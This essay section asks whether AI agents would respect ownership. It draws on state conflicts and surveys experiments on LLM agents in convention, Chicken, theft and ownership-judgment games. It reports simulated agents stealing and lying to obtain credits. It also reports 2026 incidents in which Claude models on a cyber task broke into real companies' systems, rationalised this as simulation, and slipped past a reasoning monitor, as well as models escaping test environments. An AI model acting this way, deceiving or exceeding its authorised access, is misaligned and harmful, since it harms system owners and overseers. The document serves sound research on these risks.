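Russia's war against Ukraine shows what happens when enforcement is dangerous. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 and then declared four more regions to be Russian. In October 2022, 143 countries voted at the United Nations to condemn those annexations and five voted against. Many governments imposed sanctions, and Ukraine's supporters sent large amounts of weapons and money. They did not send their armies to fight, largely because Russia has nuclear weapons. Their support did much to help Ukraine keep its government and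 most of its land, but at the start of 2026 Russia still held about a fifth of the country.

Ukraine was also able to do its own fighting, so its supporters could help by supplying weapons. People who could do nothing useful in a conflict between AI systems would need protectors willing to do all the fighting for them.

A norm of respecting territory also protects only those whom others recognise as owners. In September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, where ethnic Armenians had governed themselves for three decades, and more than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled within days. Other governments had always recognised the region as part of Azerbaijan, so under the rule that protected Kuwait, the attack changed no border. AI systems could defend one another's territory as firmly as states defended Kuwait, yet regard everything on Earth as already belonging to one of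 them.

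## What present AI agents do with conventions and boundaries

Animals and governments are only indirect evidence about AI, but researchers can also test today's AI systems in similar situations. Most have used language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can act as agents when a program gives them the rules of a game and carries out their moves. These agents settle on conventions easily. Researchers have tested much less often whether they leave each other's things alone, and have hardly tested this with agents that differ greatly from each other.

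### Agreeing on a letter

The best-known experiment studied a convention unrelated to property. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 copies of one model at random. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten. Partners gained 100 points each if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could remember only its last five meetings, and its instructions never mentioned a wider population.

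If 60% of possible partners say Q and 40% say M, saying Q earns an average of 40 points and saying M earns 10, so a small lead tends to grow. Populations of each of the four models (three versions of Meta's Llama, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter, three of the four within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also did so.

The agents settled on some letters far more often than others, even when they showed no preference on their first move. A preference developed as they reacted to early successes and failures. By analogy, someone who tested AI systems one at a time might fail to predict which property rule a whole population would adopt.

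Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different letter from the one the population had agreed on. When there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population switched to their letter. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

No letter in this game suits one agent better than another, so no agent has a reason to defend the old one. A change in property rules would have losers who resist it and winners who push for it, so the game doesn't show whether a few persistent thieves could destroy property conventions.

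Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with 12 open models, and ten of them formed conventions. Bin Tareaf tried to overturn nine of these conventions by having a minority of the population commit to an alternative. Two conventions changed with a minority of 20%, two with 30% and three with 40%. The other two did not change even with 40%. In an earlier experiment, human groups changed their conventions when the minority reached between 21 and 25%.

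The copies agreed partly because they favored the same names from the start. When Bin Tareaf showed each agent the names in its own random order, copies of seven of the eight models still agreed every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Two AI systems from different developers, or an AI and a person, would share fewer preferences.

### Do the agents respond to the stakes?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that results like these follow largely from payoffs the experimenter chose. This is a fair criticism of the letter game, since agents that score points for matching will probably match.

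In other games, payoffs explain little of what models do. Bin Tareaf had models respond to offers of a share of 100 points. Normally a player who rejects an offer gets nothing, but in one version rejecting one earned a guaranteed 40 points. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason at length reliably rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. The models may have been repeating what they had read about human players, who often reject offers below about a third of the total.

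This matters because C > V protects an owner only if the intruder responds to C and V. A model that ignores the payoffs might respect an owner it could profitably rob, or attack one that would ruin it.

Researchers have tested language models in Chicken, also called the hawk-dove game. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on games, both agents gave way in 77% of Chicken games. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave agents personalities and found that they gave way 53% of the time on average. Given that study's payoffs, an agent playing a single round would do better to attack if more than a third of its opponents gave way, so these agents were more peaceful than simple self-interest would suggest.

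*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) comes closer to testing how unlike agents treat each other. With no information about their opponent, most models gave way about 90% of the time. When told how similar the opponent was, most gave way even more often. But when told the similarity was zero, Google's Gemini gave way only 70% of the time, and Google's smaller model, Gemma, never did. The similarity was only a number in the instructions, so the results show how models react to being told that an opponent is different, not how agents that really differ behave.

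Chicken has no owner and no intruder, so these results can't show whether agents would respect possession. Two agents that both yield avoid a fight without settling who owns what. A population in which everyone yields is also all doves, so a single hawk can exploit it.

### Territory and theft

Google DeepMind built games about territory before language models were commonly used as agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes one in which agents claim resources by colouring them and can zap each other. In one test, a newcomer that grabs as much as it can joins eight agents that trained together. The designers thought the eight should often zap it early, so they could divide the resources by whatever convention they had developed in training. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added a maze whose layout changes every time, so players can't rely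 on a fixed border.

Later simulations gave language models similar choices. Agents in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024) started with land and food, and each day they could farm, trade, donate or rob. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports clashes over territory and agents jointly defending an area. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents competed for energy, and only those running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash became aggressive. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty, as expected of agents with limited wants.

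*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed counts of theft from an experiment with five simulated towns, each run for 15 days. Each town had ten agents that could run out of energy and die. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents could still commit them. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The rates below are the share of an agent's actions that broke these rules.

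| Model | Agents in mixed town | Thefts in mixed town | Rate in mixed town | Rate in own town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 20 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 1 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0.04% | 0% |

Two of the Gemini agents committed all 20 of that model's thefts, while the third stole nothing. Grok agents broke the rules far less often in the mixed town than in the Grok town, perhaps because most of their neighbours were law-abiding. But the comparison is weak, because the figures come from one representative run of each town and everyone in the Grok town was dead within four days. The experiment also tested whether agents obey a written rule, so it doesn't show whether they would arrive at the rule themselves.

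The agents in the Claude town never stole, but they lied to get credits, which paid for computing. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits begged for more by claiming to have none. The agents that gave credits consented, but only because they believed the lie. An AI that never stole could still get much of what people own by deceiving them.

There is also little sign that these agents would reliably enforce a norm. In a game where Bin Tareaf's agents contributed to a common fund, letting them punish each other reduced final contributions in four of nine models, although punishment usually increases contributions among people. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish cheats and anyone who failed to punish a cheat. When the instructions made the agents very bold and vengeful,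 almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished cheats.

### Recognising an owner

Language models are fairly good at judging who owns something. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 versions of various models. Each divided 100 points among the claimants. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, agreement between two people averaged 0.700, and agreement between a person and a model averaged 0.698.

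The models disagreed with people in some cases. In one, someone uncovers a piece of amber but loses it to a wave before picking it up, and another person later finds it and takes it. People typically gave the second person all the points. The models split into two groups, one typically giving that person 40 points and the other 70.

Xiao and colleagues also compared disputes in which other people did or didn't recognise a later holder as the owner. When others did, the models gave the holder about 16 more points, while human participants gave about 4 fewer. If AI systems behaved as they judged, they might be too ready to accept a new owner whom other AI systems had already accepted.

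The models were judging other people's disputes and had nothing to gain from their answers. In Critch's terms, the study shows that models largely recognise human ownership norms, but not that they will follow them.

### When the test was real

In 2026 several AI systems crossed real boundaries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in July, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth in September. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. A set-up mistake had left the model connected to the real internet, and it broke into other organisations' systems. The instructions did not specify which systems it was allowed to enter.

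OpenAI had already disclosed that several of its models escaped from a test environment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

A model might do this because it doesn't realise that a system belongs to someone, or it might realise and do it anyway. Anthropic's cases include both.

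Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. But it wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model was significantly less likely to continue, so permission made at least some difference to its behaviour.

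An internal research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It stopped attacking when it discovered its mistake, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the test from points partway through. This suggests that a failure to recognize the real internet may not fully explain the model's behavior.

Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Other copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic made the evidence clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It could probably have recognised the boundary, but it seems to have cared more about finishing the task than about finding out whether the systems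 were real.

Anthropic hasn't yet studied the fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth. A separate incident suggests that the false statement about internet access isn't the whole explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

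An agent that cares too little about owners can therefore seem to be only mistaken about who they are. In the models of uncertain ownership, intruders make mistakes at random, but here the mistakes made it easier to finish the task. An agent that reasons this way could sincerely support a rule against trespass and still keep concluding that the rule doesn't apply.

An AI agent's excuses might also convince other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. AI systems meant to punish intruders could make the same mistake.

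Still, these models were carrying out attacks that people had asked for. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, tried to escape oversight or worked with other agents. The incidents are good evidence that a model can disregard owners while pursuing a narrow task, but they provide little evidence of how an AI that wants people's resources for itself would behave.

### What a better experiment would vary

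All these language models learned from human writing, which is full of rules about property, and their developers then trained them to behave acceptably. A model that respects an owner may only be repeating what people taught it. These experiments therefore can't test Critch's expectation that agents with no human background will work out the rule for themselves. The models also lacked decisive power, since people could always switch them off.

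A more useful experiment would give something to one agent, let another try to take it, and vary the second agent's chance of winning. If winning gains V = 4 and losing subtracts C = 10, an agent that responds only to the payoffs should attack only when its chance of winning exceeds about 71%. An agent that respects possession as a rule would hold back even at 99%. An agent that goes by group membership instead would treat human and AI owners differently at the same odds.

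The agents should also be more different from one another. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) discusses "other-play", which concerns how well agents can coordinate when they can't assume that the others reason as they do or use the same labels. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) puts people and AI agents in one game, but the players are describing pictures and everybody gains by agreeing. An ownership experiment would need agents with conflicting goals, and some that had never read about property. The latter could be agents like those in Melting Pot, which learn by trial and error. If they developed respect for possession more often than its reverse, that would support Critch.

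Researchers would also have to look beyond what the agents do, because an agent waiting for a better chance to steal may behave just like one that respects the owner. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' behaviour in 24 games with their reasoning and messages, and found that cooperative behaviour can accompany opportunistic reasoning.

The agent's belief about whether anything real is at stake is the hardest factor to vary. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, acted in seriously harmful ways about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.
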